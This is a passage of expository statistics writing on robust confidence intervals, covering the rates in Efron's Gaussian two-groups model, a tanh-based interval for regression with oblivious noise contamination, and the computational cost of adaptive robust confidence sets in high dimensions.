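Confidence intervals can be shorter if the kind of contamination is restricted. In Bradley Efron's two-groups model, a bad observation has the wrong mean but the same normal measurement noise as a good one. This could happen if a laboratory measures every sample properly but some samples contain the wrong type of cell. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, find that when σ is known and ε is unknown, the shortest possible interval on clean data has length of order σn^(−1/4). If σ is also unknown, no interval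 can be shorter than order σn^(−1/8). For a million observations, these orders are 0.03σ and 0.18σ, compared with 0.001σ when ε is known to be zero.

A rough calculation explains both powers. Clean data with mean 0 resemble a population in which 95% of the observations have mean r and 5% have mean −19r, because both have an overall mean of 0. Their variances differ by 19r², and we can detect such a difference from n observations once r² is of order 1/√n, which gives r of order n^(−1/4). If σ is unknown, a smaller σ can offset the extra variance, and a suitable mixture of bad groups can remove the difference in skewness too. The remaining difference is of order r⁴, which gives r of order n^(−1/8).

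In regression the cost can disappear. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, assume oblivious contamination, which is independent of the predictors. With one predictor x and responses y = βx + z, their interval contains every β for which

|Σ tanh(xᵢβ − yᵢ)·xᵢ| ≤ 1.5·√(log(2/δ))·√(Σxᵢ²),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. At the true β, each term is tanh(−zᵢ)·xᵢ. The function tanh keeps the first factor between −1 and 1, however large the error. If the predictor is symmetric about zero and independent of the errors, the terms average to zero whatever the errors are. The limit on the right is therefore valid without any knowledge of ε.

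The length of this interval is of order 1/(√n·(1 − ε)), which is the best possible order even when ε is known. On clean normal data with a standard normal predictor, the 95% interval is about 2.4 times as long as the least-squares one, and this ratio does not grow with the sample size. With p predictors, the guarantee requires n to be large compared with p². In a location problem, the predictor always equals 1, so one-sided errors no longer cancel. If the contamination is symmetric, the errors do cancel, and the standard interval for a median, which runs between two of the ordered observations, is valid for any ε.

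High-dimensional data add a computational cost. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, show that for a normal mean in d dimensions, the smallest diameter of a valid confidence region is of order

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

The known way to achieve it combines one-dimensional intervals in every direction, which is infeasible to compute. A statistical query algorithm whose region has a diameter of order 1/√m provably needs either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that the sample size must grow like d to a power proportional to m. Halving the diameter therefore multiplies that exponent by four. By contrast, a point estimate of the same mean attains the best rate, √(d/n) + ε, in polynomial time and without knowledge of ε.
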